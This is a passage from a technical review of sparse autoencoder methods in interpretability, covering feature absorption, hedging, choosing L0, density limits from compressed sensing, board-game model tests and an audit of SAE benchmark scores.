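| Five colours and three shapes, composed | 8 | 15 | 7.75 | 15 |

Merging lowers the count, as in hedging and in the families of Zhang and colleagues. In hedging, though, the count falls because a latent is missing. The mixing changes the direction of the remaining latent, so it affects the recovery rate more than the count.

Absorption leaves the number of latents unchanged but shifts activation from the parent to the child. This makes the shares more equal and raises the effective count if the child is rare, but does the opposite if the child accompanies the parent most of the time. For this pair, the effective count stays the same when the child is present in about 56 per cent of the parent's appearances, though other features in the layer would change that percentage.

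As described earlier, splitting one planted feature into several latents raises the count. In a hierarchy, whether the higher count is correct depends on whether the parent counts as a feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a latent for base64 text, an encoding of data as letters and digits, that splits into separate latents for digits and letters in a larger SAE. The count rises compared with the smaller SAE, but if an experimenter had planted the parent as well as its children, a dictionary with only the children would be one feature short. The same paper argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", so splitting is not evidence that a network lacks the general feature.

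Composition can greatly raise the count, because the number of combinations is the product of the set sizes, while the number of planted features is their sum. With two colours and two shapes, both numbers are four, so the count is correct even though every latent is 45 degrees from the nearest planted feature.

### Nested features in superposition

The experiments on hedging and absorption used a few perpendicular features in a space with more dimensions than features. This isolates the effect of correlation, but the planted features were not in superposition. Plascencia tested nested features in a more crowded space, with 256 random directions in 64 dimensions. The features formed 128 pairs, and in a chosen share of these pairs the child could fire only when its parent did. An existing proof shows that, for two such features, the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for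 the combination, as in absorption.

That combined latent would count as a merge under Plascencia's criterion, but none of the 200 SAEs had one, even when every pair was nested. None of another 3,300 SAEs trained with a faster procedure had one either. Some features had two matching latents, but only in SAEs with 512 latents.

The SAEs had hardly found the features, so this result doesn't show that nesting is harmless in superposition. An SAE has to learn something close to the parent and child before it can absorb one into the other. With 256 latents and the strongest penalty, the median best cosine was 0.58 with no nested pairs and 0.47 when all were nested. Close to half of the latents were active on each input, but at most about 3 per cent of the features were. Either nesting or rarity could explain the small decline in cosine, because a nested child fired 32 times less often than an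 independent feature.

### Matryoshka training and other remedies

Matryoshka SAEs were designed to address absorption. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so a parent latent that stopped firing for some children would leave an error that no other early latent could correct. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, using a planted tree of features in 20 dimensions and as many latents as features. In a standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. The Matryoshka SAE recovered parents and children with only slight mixing.

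However, the early latents form a narrow SAE, so they are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues studied this using data with one parent feature and three child features. They trained a Matryoshka SAE whose inner level had one latent, and multiplied that level's loss by a weight β. When β was very high, the parent's latent mixed in the child features. When β was 0, the children's latents absorbed the parent feature. At β = 0.25 the two errors nearly cancelled, and the SAE was almost perfect.

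The SAEs in this test started from the correct solution, so the result shows that balanced training preserves that solution but not that training would find it. The balance also depended on the children being equally common. When they fired on 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the parent's appearances, no single β worked for all three. The best compromise, β = 0.17, left slight absorption of the parent by the rarest child and slight hedging with the most common one.

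Results on larger planted data are mixed. On SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs came first in one study and last in the comparison by Korznikov and colleagues. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adapted the code of Bussmann and colleagues to test Matching Pursuit SAEs, which, according to Plascencia's summary, capture hierarchical structure that ordinary SAEs miss. However, Matching Pursuit SAEs recovered the features poorly on SynthSAEBench.

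### Testing a superposition measure on correlated features

It is unclear whether anyone has validated a superposition measure on correlated planted features. The main test of the entropy count varied only sparsity, by design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use their correlated benchmark to score dictionaries rather than estimates of the number of features. Prieto and colleagues suggest using their word data to evaluate SAEs but leave this to future work.

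Their data would suit such a test because the experimenter knows both the words and the trained weights. Each network would need its own reference count, since a stronger correlation can change both how many words the network represents and the estimator's error. Changing which words occur together while keeping each word's frequency fixed would separate the effects of nesting and rarity, which are confounded in Plascencia's experiment. Training several SAEs on the same network would then show how much of the remaining error comes from the dictionary.

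## Denser activity and the wrong sparsity setting

Features that are active more often interfere with one another on more inputs, and beyond some density no method can separate them. An SAE can also fail on sparse features if the experimenter sets its L0 too low or too high. A wrong L0 is easier to correct than dense activity, if the experimenter can find out how many features are active on an average input.

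### Why recovery needs sparsity

A layer with m dimensions produces m numbers per input, and a decoder has to work out the values of d features from them. If d is larger than m, infinitely many lists of feature values give the same activation, but sparsity rules out almost all of them. If two different lists, each with at most k active features, gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would show that some set of at most 2k feature directions is linearly dependent. Random directions have no such set if 2k is at most m, so only one list is that sparse.

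With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, this condition holds easily. But there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 features out of 3,200, so a decoder can't try them all. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, studies methods that avoid this search. The standard one looks for the list with the smallest sum of absolute values that reproduces the activation. If the directions are known, the width it needs is of the order

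m ≈ k ln(d/k)

Shi and colleagues contrast this with using a single linear map to recover every combination of k active features, which requires a width nearly proportional to k².

The formula leaves out constants. For random directions, non-negative values and no noise, a sharper result puts the required width at the smallest value, over all τ, of

k(1 + τ²) + (d − k)·E[max(g − τ, 0)²]

where g is a standard Gaussian number. The table applies both formulas to the two large generators from 2026.

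| | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features, d | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Active on an average input, k | 20 | 34 |
| k ln(d/k) | about 101 | about 210 |
| Sharper threshold | about 117 | about 250 |
| Dimensions available | 100 | 768 |

SynthSAEBench has about three times the width it needs, but the other generator is slightly too narrow by either formula. Even with the true directions, the standard method would recover the exact values only on the roughly one quarter of inputs that have up to about 16 active features.

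Linear probes detected the common features in SynthSAEBench almost perfectly, even though the quadratic rule for linear maps would suggest that the benchmark is too dense, since 34² is 1,156. The probes only had to handle typical inputs rather than every possible combination, and to detect whether a feature was present rather than recover its value.

### Whether the denser generator is too hard

The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' generator when all of them fired equally often. The failures of BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on the same features are therefore hard to dismiss as inevitable, even though the generator lies at the edge of what is readable.

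The thresholds apply to reading all the feature values on one input when the directions are known. They do not measure how hard it is to learn the directions. Learning them is harder because the SAE has to find both directions and values, but easier because errors on single inputs can average out over millions of inputs. Interference makes a simple encoder activate mostly wrong features in this data, but a latent close to a feature's direction still fires more often when that feature is present. The feature is therefore more common among the inputs on which the latent fires, which can pull the latent's decoder column towards the feature's direction.

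The generator is thus too dense for anyone to read most inputs exactly, but an SAE can still learn the directions. Density may have made training more fragile, but it can't by itself explain why three designs recovered almost nothing.

Density explains the results with heavy-tailed firing rates even less well, and rarity is the likelier cause. Most active features there come from the minority that fire often, so a decoder that uses the firing frequencies has fewer likely combinations to distinguish. Replacing 3,200 in the simple formula with the effective count of 880 gives a width of about 76, below 100. Single inputs should therefore be easier to read, yet TopK's recovery fell to 43 per cent.

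A useful test would vary density while keeping everything else fixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso multiplied all the firing probabilities in SynthSAEBench by a common factor, and the SAE designs kept broadly the same ranking. However, they only made the features sparser, and they reduced the SAEs' L0 by the same factor, so their test does not show at what density recovery fails.

In a trained network, density also lowers the correct count, as in the example of two features sharing one dimension, so a superposition estimate should fall as features become denser. The estimate would also fall if the SAE stopped finding features that the network still represents. An experimenter can tell these two causes apart only by working out from the network's weights how many features it represents at each density.

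### A theory of shrinking and vanishing features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. Their paper, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, rests on strong assumptions:

- The features are independent and have the same distribution. Each is zero with probability S and positive otherwise.
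- Feature directions that overlap form antipodal pairs, triangles or similar evenly spread groups, and different groups are perpendicular.
- The SAE has at least as many latents as there are features. Its encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder matrix, and it has no biases and no sparsity penalty.

Cui and colleagues show in their first theorem that the planted directions are then an optimal dictionary. An SAE with this dictionary would have a perfect recovery rate by any cosine rule. They describe a failure in the latent values instead, and illustrate it with two examples.

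| Directions | True values | Latent values |
|---|---|---|
| One feature with its own dimension, and an antipodal pair | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Three features at 120 degrees in a plane | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

They call the first case shrinking and the second vanishing. In the shrinking case, the strongest feature has a value of 1.0, but the largest latent value belongs to a feature with a value of 0.5. Someone reading the latents would misidentify the strongest feature.

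No decoder could have avoided the error in the first case. The shared dimension has the value 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, exactly as if the pair had been active at 0.2 and 0, so the two cases can't be distinguished. In the triangle, less information is lost than the SAE's output suggests. Subtracting 0.3 from all three values leaves the activation unchanged, so a sparse decoder could return 0.4, 0.2 and 0 and reproduce the activation exactly. The SAE returns only the first feature because its encoder computes each latent separately.

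The triangle also contradicts the theorem. An SAE with four latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis of the plane, reconstructs every activation exactly. The theorem allows three or more latents, but the planted directions leave an error in this example, so they can't be optimal once the SAE has a fourth latent.

Cui and colleagues also prove that as S approaches 1, the planted directions become optimal whenever no two features have a positive inner product. This is correct, because almost every nonempty input then contains a single feature, and the ReLU removes the negative interference. Their further claim, that no other dictionary is optimal when there are as many latents as features, is false. Two antipodal pairs of features in a plane are a counterexample. Rotating all four latents by 45 degrees still gives exact reconstruction, and without a sparsity penalty, using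 two latents where one would do does not increase the loss. Extremely sparse data are therefore not enough to identify the features if the SAE isn't also trained to be sparse.

The condition on inner products also restricts the theory to mild superposition. At most 2m directions fit in m dimensions if no two have a positive inner product, so the theory covers at most two features per dimension. The two large generators have 32 and 21 features per dimension.

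### Reweighting the reconstruction loss

Cui and colleagues propose a remedy, the reweighted SAE, which multiplies the reconstruction error in each dimension of the activation by a weight. They start from the difference between two losses, the error in reconstructing the activations and the error in recovering the feature values. If the dictionary consists of the planted directions and e is the list of errors in the feature values, the difference is

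eᵀ(WᵀW − I)e

where I is the identity matrix. The weights change WᵀW in this expression, and suitable weights make the difference smaller. Cui and colleagues recommend weights near 1 for dimensions that carry one feature and smaller weights for dimensions that several features share. Because the features are unknown in practice, they use the variance of each dimension as a proxy for how few features it carries.

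The method was tested on a toy network with 200 features in 20 dimensions, using SAEs with 200 latents. In standard SAEs, each latent responded to fewer features as the data became sparser, as the theory predicts. When the features were dense, the reweighted SAE recovered their values with less error than the standard SAE and reconstructed the activations about equally well. But this network has ten features per dimension, and the theory allows at most two.

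The argument for the weights is also incomplete, because it compares the two losses for one fixed dictionary and does not show that training on the weighted loss leads to a better dictionary. In this test, 40 of the 200 latents could reconstruct every activation exactly, using two opposite latents per dimension. An error of zero stays zero under any weights, so the two losses have the same best solutions, and the improvement must come from the course of training.

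On Pythia-160M, a small language model, reweighting raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average over 12 layers. It also improved results on a Llama model and an image network. The interpretability score is weak evidence of recovery, because the partly random SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did almost as well as fully trained ones on a similar test.

### Too few or too many active latents

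*Sparse but Wrong*, by the two researchers who later built SynthSAEBench, examines what happens when an SAE's L0 differs from the true L0, the average number of features active per input. Its smallest test has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise uncorrelated.

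A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, so that any change had to come from the loss. The latents for the four features other than f₀ each took on a positive amount of f₀ but nothing of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, they took on a negative amount of f₀, and when it was zero, they did not mix at all. Mixing increased as L0 fell towards 1.7. Below that, the latents barely resembled the features.

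This is a form of hedging. The narrow SAEs described earlier had too few latents for the features. Here each feature has a latent, but too few latents can be active at once. Negative mixing may be the more widespread problem in language, because most topics rarely occur together. The researchers' example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

A larger test used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. (The paper's firing probabilities fall evenly from 0.345 to 0.05, which would give an L0 of 9.9. The 0.345 is probably a misprint, since starting at 0.39 would give 11.) When the SAE's L0 was also set to 11, it learned every feature. At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At 18, some latents were degenerate mixtures, but many were still correct.

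Setting L0 too high can do more damage when there are more features than dimensions. In Bal's network with 8 dimensions, an average input activates only about 1.1 of the 22 kept features, and the SAEs with 13 active latents did no better than a random dictionary. With the 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, it is harder for an SAE to reconstruct inputs well from the wrong directions than in Bal's network.

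The researchers also changed L0 during training. An SAE that started with 20 active latents and gradually decreased to 11 learned the correct features. One that started with 2 and increased to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end. So when the right L0 is unknown, starting too high and decreasing it seems safer.

### Why better reconstruction can favour wrong features

Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower error at each L0. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that this method can lead them to reject a perfect dictionary. In the test with 50 features, the trained SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the 50 true directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88.

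An SAE with a perfect dictionary but too few active latents has to leave some active features out of each reconstruction. A mixed latent reconstructs part of what is missing. The paper illustrates this with two perpendicular features and an SAE that can use only one latent per input. The first feature appears alone on 40 per cent of inputs and with the second on another 40 per cent, always at a value of 1.

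| Direction of the latent | Error when the first is alone | Error when both are active | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first feature exactly | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| First and second in proportions 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The example keeps the SAE's other latent on the second feature. If that latent can move too, the SAE can reconstruct every input exactly, using one latent at a time, by placing one latent on the first feature and the other midway between the two features. This is absorption, and here it has the lowest possible error without any L1 penalty.

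For any number of features, the researchers prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error if some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use. Suppose latent i fires while an active feature j is left out. Tilting the latent towards feature j by a small amount ε lowers the error in proportion to ε and adds an error proportional only to ε². The size of the initial gain is

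2ε × P × E[mᵢmⱼ]

where P is the probability of this situation and the average of the product of the two features' values, mᵢ and mⱼ, covers only inputs where it occurs.

The paper concludes that mixing helps whenever features occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. But in its own experiment, uncorrelated features did not mix. The formula also can't explain negative mixing, because the values are positive and their product always favours a tilt towards the other feature. These mismatches probably arise because the proof assumes an SAE without biases, whereas the trained SAEs have a decoder bias that can supply the average of whatever the latents leave out. Once the bias supplies that average, tilting a latent helps only if the rest of the missing feature varies with the latent's activity. Mixing then has the same sign as the correlation, and independent features don't mix, as in the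 experiments.

A comparison at the true L0 would avoid this bias against the correct dictionary, but researchers don't know the true L0 of a language model.
Using the right L0 also doesn't guarantee success, since Korznikov and colleagues set it correctly for the three designs that failed.

### Estimating L0 from the dictionary

To find the right L0 without knowing the features, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes decoder pairwise cosine similarity. This is the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder columns:

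c_dec = average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs i < j

If the features are perpendicular, a perfect dictionary scores 0. If two latents both include some of a third feature g, with cosines γᵢ and γⱼ to it, the cosine between them becomes γᵢγⱼ, so mixing raises the average score. The researchers train SAEs at many values of L0 and look for the one with the lowest score.

With 50 features in 100 dimensions, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave similar results, and their L0 stayed close to 11 across a wide range of penalty strengths. The method also worked for SAEs with only 25 latents. The 25 most common features have an L0 of 7.6, and the score was lowest near that value, although hedging still left some mixing. The best L0 therefore depends on the SAE's width as well as on the data. The SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on SynthSAEBench had latents for only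 a quarter of the features, which may be why an L0 of 25 suited most of them even though the true L0 is 34.

One run did involve superposition, with the same 50 features in 40 dimensions. The features' directions had to overlap, so even a perfect dictionary would have scored above 0. Across five random seeds, the score was still roughly lowest at the true L0.

This is a mild test, with 1.25 features per dimension. In denser packings, a low score is much less informative. Korznikov and colleagues planted random directions, and two random directions in 100 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.08. The correct dictionary and an untrained one therefore both score about 0.08. The measure can detect latents that wrongly share a component, but not latents that point in unrelated wrong directions. If a network places correlated features close together, as the toy networks did, the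 correct dictionary could score worse than one with more evenly spread directions.

The researchers also tried the method on Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model. The score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and performance on a set of classification tasks peaked near the same point. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that people who train SAEs usually set it too low. Some of the curves were nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so the researchers recommend the score mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones, and advise using it alongside other evaluations.

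They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise the score. This worked very well in toy models but took a lot of tuning on language models. A single L0 may also be too high for some latents and too low for others. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to fire too often while others fired too rarely. The separate thresholds of JumpReLU SAEs may explain why they coped with a high L0 better than BatchTopK SAEs did.

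SynthSAEBench shows that L0 affects when latents fire as well as their directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 increased recall and reduced precision, because latents missed fewer appearances of their features but fired more often when those features were absent. No L0 between 15 and 45 gave both high precision and high recall, whereas the supervised probes had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97.

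### Measuring how many features are active

Another approach is to estimate the number of active features directly. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, learned a dictionary and a sparse list of coefficients for each activation, using an L1 penalty of strength λ. They then compared four measures:

- **Non-zero coefficients:** the average number per activation.
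- **Final loss:** the value of the training loss, including the penalty.
- **Average coefficient norm:** the average sum of the coefficients, divided by the average largest coefficient.
- **Normalised loss:** the final loss divided by λ times the average largest coefficient. With perfect reconstruction it equals the average coefficient norm, and otherwise it also includes a penalty for the reconstruction error.

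Their main test used 1,024 random directions in 256 dimensions as the true features, with feature values between 0 and 1 and a little noise. The learned dictionary had 2,048 directions. The number of non-zero coefficients overestimated the true number of active features, and the final loss was not comparable because it depends on the scale of the activations. The other two measures followed the correct value up to about 20 and then levelled off.

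The correct value in this test is half the number of active features, because their average strength is one half. The measures therefore worked up to about 40 active features, for which k ln(d/k) is about 130, or half the number of dimensions. With 256 features in 64 dimensions, they poorly distinguished data with 20 active features from non-sparse data. The formula gives 51 there, close to the full width. However, when Deng and colleagues doubled the number of features in 256 dimensions, the measures stayed accurate up to about 32, although the problem should be harder according to the formula. Deng and colleagues expected the measures to perform worse with too many features for the width.

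They also included data without sparse features, a control that a reader of the Conjecture report had suggested. One dataset was Gaussian, one had occasional very large activations, and one had random values of plus or minus one in every dimension. The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss clearly distinguished all three from sparse data. The number of non-zero coefficients failed on the dataset with very large activations, and the final loss failed on the Gaussian one.

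The normalised loss indicated that activations in several small language models were sparser than Gaussian data. In four versions of the language model BERT, the first and last layers were the sparsest. These results support the assumption that a few features are active at a time, but they do not give the total number of features. A layer with 1,000 features and one with 100,000 could have the same number active on an average input.

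Setting an SAE's L0 directly from the measures would also be unsafe, because they discount weak features. In the planted data, an estimate of 10 would be correct when 20 features are active. A TopK SAE with k set to 10 would then have half the active latents it needs and would be likely to mix correlated features. To convert the estimate into an L0, a researcher would need to know how feature strengths vary.

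*Sparse but Wrong* discusses two later ways of choosing L0. One is to pick the SAE that gives the shortest overall description of the activations, but the SAEs must reconstruct the activations about equally well, so this method can't compare different values of L0 at a fixed width. The other is to assume that features are nearly perpendicular and add latents on each input until the length of their sum is close to the length of the activation. This lets L0 vary between inputs, but it adds another setting to the loss that may affect L0.

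## Tests on trained networks whose variables are partly known

Networks trained on small formal tasks, such as playing a board game or computing a simple function, fall between networks trained on fully planted data and ordinary networks. The experimenter knows which variables the task depends on and can find their values for every input, but does not know which features the network forms from them. The network may store a variable along one direction, split it into special cases, combine it with others or never represent it. The experimenter can use such a network to test whether a dictionary contains a given variable, but does not know how many features the network has in total.

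### Parity tasks

Bereska and colleagues used a task of this kind to test whether their entropy count approaches a fixed value as the SAE gets larger. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. Each input had 12 data bits, four for each of three tasks, and three control bits that selected one task. The network had to determine whether that task's four bits contained an odd number of ones. Its hidden layer had 64 units, and the SAEs had between 32 and 1,024 latents, or 0.5 to 16 times the hidden layer's width.

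With L1 coefficients of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features entirely. They conclude that a suitable penalty makes the count reflect the network's own structure.

The plateau rules out one failure, an estimate that grows without limit and is therefore useless. But the penalty could produce a plateau by itself, even if there were finer structure left to capture. By the formula given earlier, a latent with a unit-length direction stays at zero unless the remaining error's projection onto that direction exceeds half the L1 coefficient. However many latents are added, they can't correct errors smaller than 0.05 when the coefficient is 0.1, or smaller than 0.005 when it is 0.01. The curve would also be flat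 if almost none of the dictionary's latents fired.

We would need an independent count of the features to know whether the plateau is at the right height. Bereska and colleagues say that the task bounds the number of meaningful features, but they don't give the bound, and several numbers are defensible. The input has 15 bits, and the tasks have three parities. Twelve hidden units are enough for all three tasks, because a network can compute the parity of four bits from their sum with four ReLU units. A more informative test would be to train networks on different numbers of tasks and check whether the plateau rises with that number.

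The same problem affects an experiment with dropout, a training method that switches off random units. As the dropout rate increased, the count on the parity tasks fell by up to half, and accuracy fell as well. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network stores each feature redundantly across several units and so can represent fewer of them. The effect was weaker in wider networks, as this explanation predicts. But dropout may also have changed the scale of the activations, and if they became smaller, the fixed L1 penalty would have set more latents to zero.

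### Transformers compiled from programs

For their other test, Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that translates a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer. They compiled two programs, one that reversed sequences of up to five digits and one that sorted them. The compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions. To force its features into superposition, they trained a matrix W that compressed the activations x into fewer dimensions and expanded them again with ReLU(WᵀWx), as in the toy networks. They also trained transformers from scratch on both tasks. All the SAEs had 100 latents and an L1 coefficient of 0.1.

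The count settled near 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, both in the compiled networks and in those trained from scratch. For reversal, ψ rose from about 0.3 at the full width to 1 at a width of about 12, mainly because the width shrank. In still narrower layers, the count fell with the width, and ψ never exceeded 1. The networks with these narrower layers became less accurate and eventually failed.

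Bereska and colleagues hoped to produce networks with a range of superposition levels. They think no superposition appeared because these tasks use their features on most inputs, so interference would be too harmful. They take the result as indirect evidence for the measure, so they make an exception here to their advice against reading its counts literally.

The best support for a literal reading is that accuracy began to fall at about the width the count predicted. The calculation didn't guarantee this match, since an SAE with 100 latents could have returned a count of up to 100. But an SAE often can't separate densely active features. If it used about one latent per dimension, the count would follow the width whether or not the network represented more features than it had dimensions. Bereska and colleagues list dense activation among the conditions under which their measure becomes less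 accurate.

Superposition also may not have had to be harmful here. Tracr gives most values of a program variable their own dimension. Two values of the same variable, such as "this digit is 2" and "this digit is 3", never occur together, so they could share a dimension in opposite directions. The ReLU would then separate them without error, as it did for anti-correlated features in the toy networks. Either training didn't find such arrangements or the SAEs didn't detect them. The values of all the program's variables are known for every input, so trying to read them from the compressed activations would help decide between these explanations.

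The compiled network could also have provided a reference count, because the experimenter knows what each of its 45 dimensions stands for before any squeezing. They could apply the entropy formula directly to those dimensions, without an SAE, and compare the result with 12. Bereska and colleagues instead attribute the gap between 45 and 12 to redundancy in the compiled network. They may be right, but the count would also fall if the network used its dimensions unequally or if the SAE merged variables.

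A third experiment tracked the count while a small network learned addition modulo 53. The network first memorised its training examples and later generalised abruptly, a pattern known as grokking. The count dropped sharply when the network generalised, and it had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of a model's complexity. The correlation is weak support for the count, because two quantities that both fall during training will correlate even if they measure different things.

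### Board positions in chess and Othello networks

Board games provide many more known variables. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two transformers trained to predict the next move from lists of moves, one in chess and one in Othello. Neither was shown a board, but earlier research had found that linear probes could read the position from their activations. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on a layer with 512 dimensions and compared the latents with properties such as "there is a knight on f3". They used 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello.

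They scored each dictionary in two ways:

- **Coverage** takes the highest F1 that any single latent achieves on each property and averages these over the properties.
- **Board reconstruction** first finds latents that indicate a property with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games. On 1,000 other games, it predicts that a property is present whenever any of its latents fires, and computes the F1 of the whole predicted board.

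The table gives the best result for each method. As a control, the researchers also trained SAEs on copies of the networks with random weights.

| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

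The control shows that the SAEs were picking up something the networks had learned. The probes could read almost all of the board, so missing information in the networks can't explain the SAEs' lower scores. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) adds evidence that the Othello network has no second linear copy of the board. Its probes were 99.4 per cent accurate. After the researchers removed those probes' directions from the activations and trained new probes, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, which is chance level for three classes.

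We would expect the gap between coverage and reconstruction if SAEs split properties into special cases. Suppose three latents each fire on a different third of the boards with a knight on f3, and never on other boards. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. Together they indicate the knight perfectly, so the dictionary would score 0.5 for coverage and 1 for reconstruction on this property. The entropy count for this one property would be three if the latents were equally active.

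The Othello coverage score may also be too low because of an error in the code. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, reused the test and noticed that it leaves out empty squares but still divides by 192 properties instead of 128, so the highest possible coverage is 0.667. If the figure of 0.52 was computed this way, the corrected figure is 0.78. The probes' score of 0.99 is above the limit, so it must have been computed differently. Cao and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs, each with roughly 220 of 8,192 latents active. Their board reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, so dictionaries with matching L0 can be far from equivalent.

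The chess probes trained by Karvonen and colleagues give a rough reference for estimates of the number of features, though they didn't make such an estimate themselves. Pawns never stand on the first or last rank, which rules out 32 of the 768 properties and leaves 736. If probes can read nearly all of these, the layer represents more properties than its 512 dimensions. The number of separately stored features could still be smaller, because a probe may infer one piece's position from the others. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the lower end of their scale of evidence for a feature and require an intervention for stronger claims.

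The SAEs' low coverage may also be less of a failure than it seems. A network that only has to predict legal moves may benefit more from representing whether a move is legal than from representing the contents of each square. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) concludes from another Othello comparison that SAEs separate compositional features more robustly than probes, which mainly detect what is useful for classification.

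Results from board games may not carry over to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionary features are far denser in an Othello network than in language models, with L0 close to the width of 128 in some late layers. Researchers still use the approach. *Playing Dumb* (2026) checked SAEs from a chess network against 93 labelled concepts because a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary has captured the structure of chess.

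### Auditing the scores used for language models

Language models don't come with a list of board properties, so researchers choose between SAEs with indirect scores. David Chanin audited six of these in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Planted data could test three of them:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on a few latents and measures how well it detects a concept.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** switches off the latents most important for one concept and measures how much more this damages the classifier for that concept than the classifiers for related ones.
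- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** is the test described earlier, in which the experimenter switches off the latents associated with a bias.

Automated interpretability and a test of edits to a model's factual knowledge need real text, so Chanin couldn't check them this way.

The planted data came from SynthSAEBench, and the 35 SAEs covered five designs at seven values of L0. Chanin built artificial versions of the three scores. The sparse probing version had 92 tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 was active, or whether at least one of two features was. Some tasks served as a control because they used only rarer features that the SAEs had no room to represent. A good score on these tasks would not mean that the SAE had learned the features.

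Chanin then ranked the SAEs by each score and compared each ranking with the rankings by MCC, which measures the directions, and by F1, which measures when latents fire. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Score | Latents used or switched off | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
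| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing was the most dependable measure, but it hardly separated good dictionaries from mediocre ones. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with accuracy above 0.99 on almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its standard setting of 10 latents was unrelated to MCC, and SAEs with better F1 tended to score worse on TPP.

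At SCR's standard setting, also 10 latents, the ideal SAE built from the planted directions ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. SCR looks acceptable at this setting only when the ideal SAE is left out. One likely reason for the low ranking is that the ideal SAE needs only one or two latents for the biased attribute, so switching off 10 also removes features unrelated to the bias. A dictionary that spreads the attribute over several latents would lose fewer unrelated features.

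SCR's correlation with MCC also ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 when Chanin changed how often features fired or how much their strengths varied. These figures are rough because each changed dataset had only five trained SAEs. Still, they give no reason to trust SCR on a language model, whose feature statistics are unknown.

Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent had the wrong direction. The sparse probing score barely changed (0.857 instead of 0.858) and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, because both use only the encoder's output. TPP and SCR fell to about zero, so they can detect a scrambled decoder, although they are poor at ranking intact ones.

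Chanin recommends avoiding TPP and SCR. The larger benchmark mentioned earlier, a version of sparse probing with 113 datasets, varied by only about 0.2 per cent when rerun on the same SAE. But when Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs with three seeds each, only 7 of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the designs from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The scores that best distinguish similar SAEs therefore include reconstruction scores, which can favour the wrong directions on planted data.

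### Choosing an SAE for a superposition estimate

A researcher who wants to use the entropy count on a language model has to choose an SAE first. The audit by sparse probing on many datasets can identify clearly bad SAEs, but it can't justify picking one of several with similar scores, even if they give different counts.

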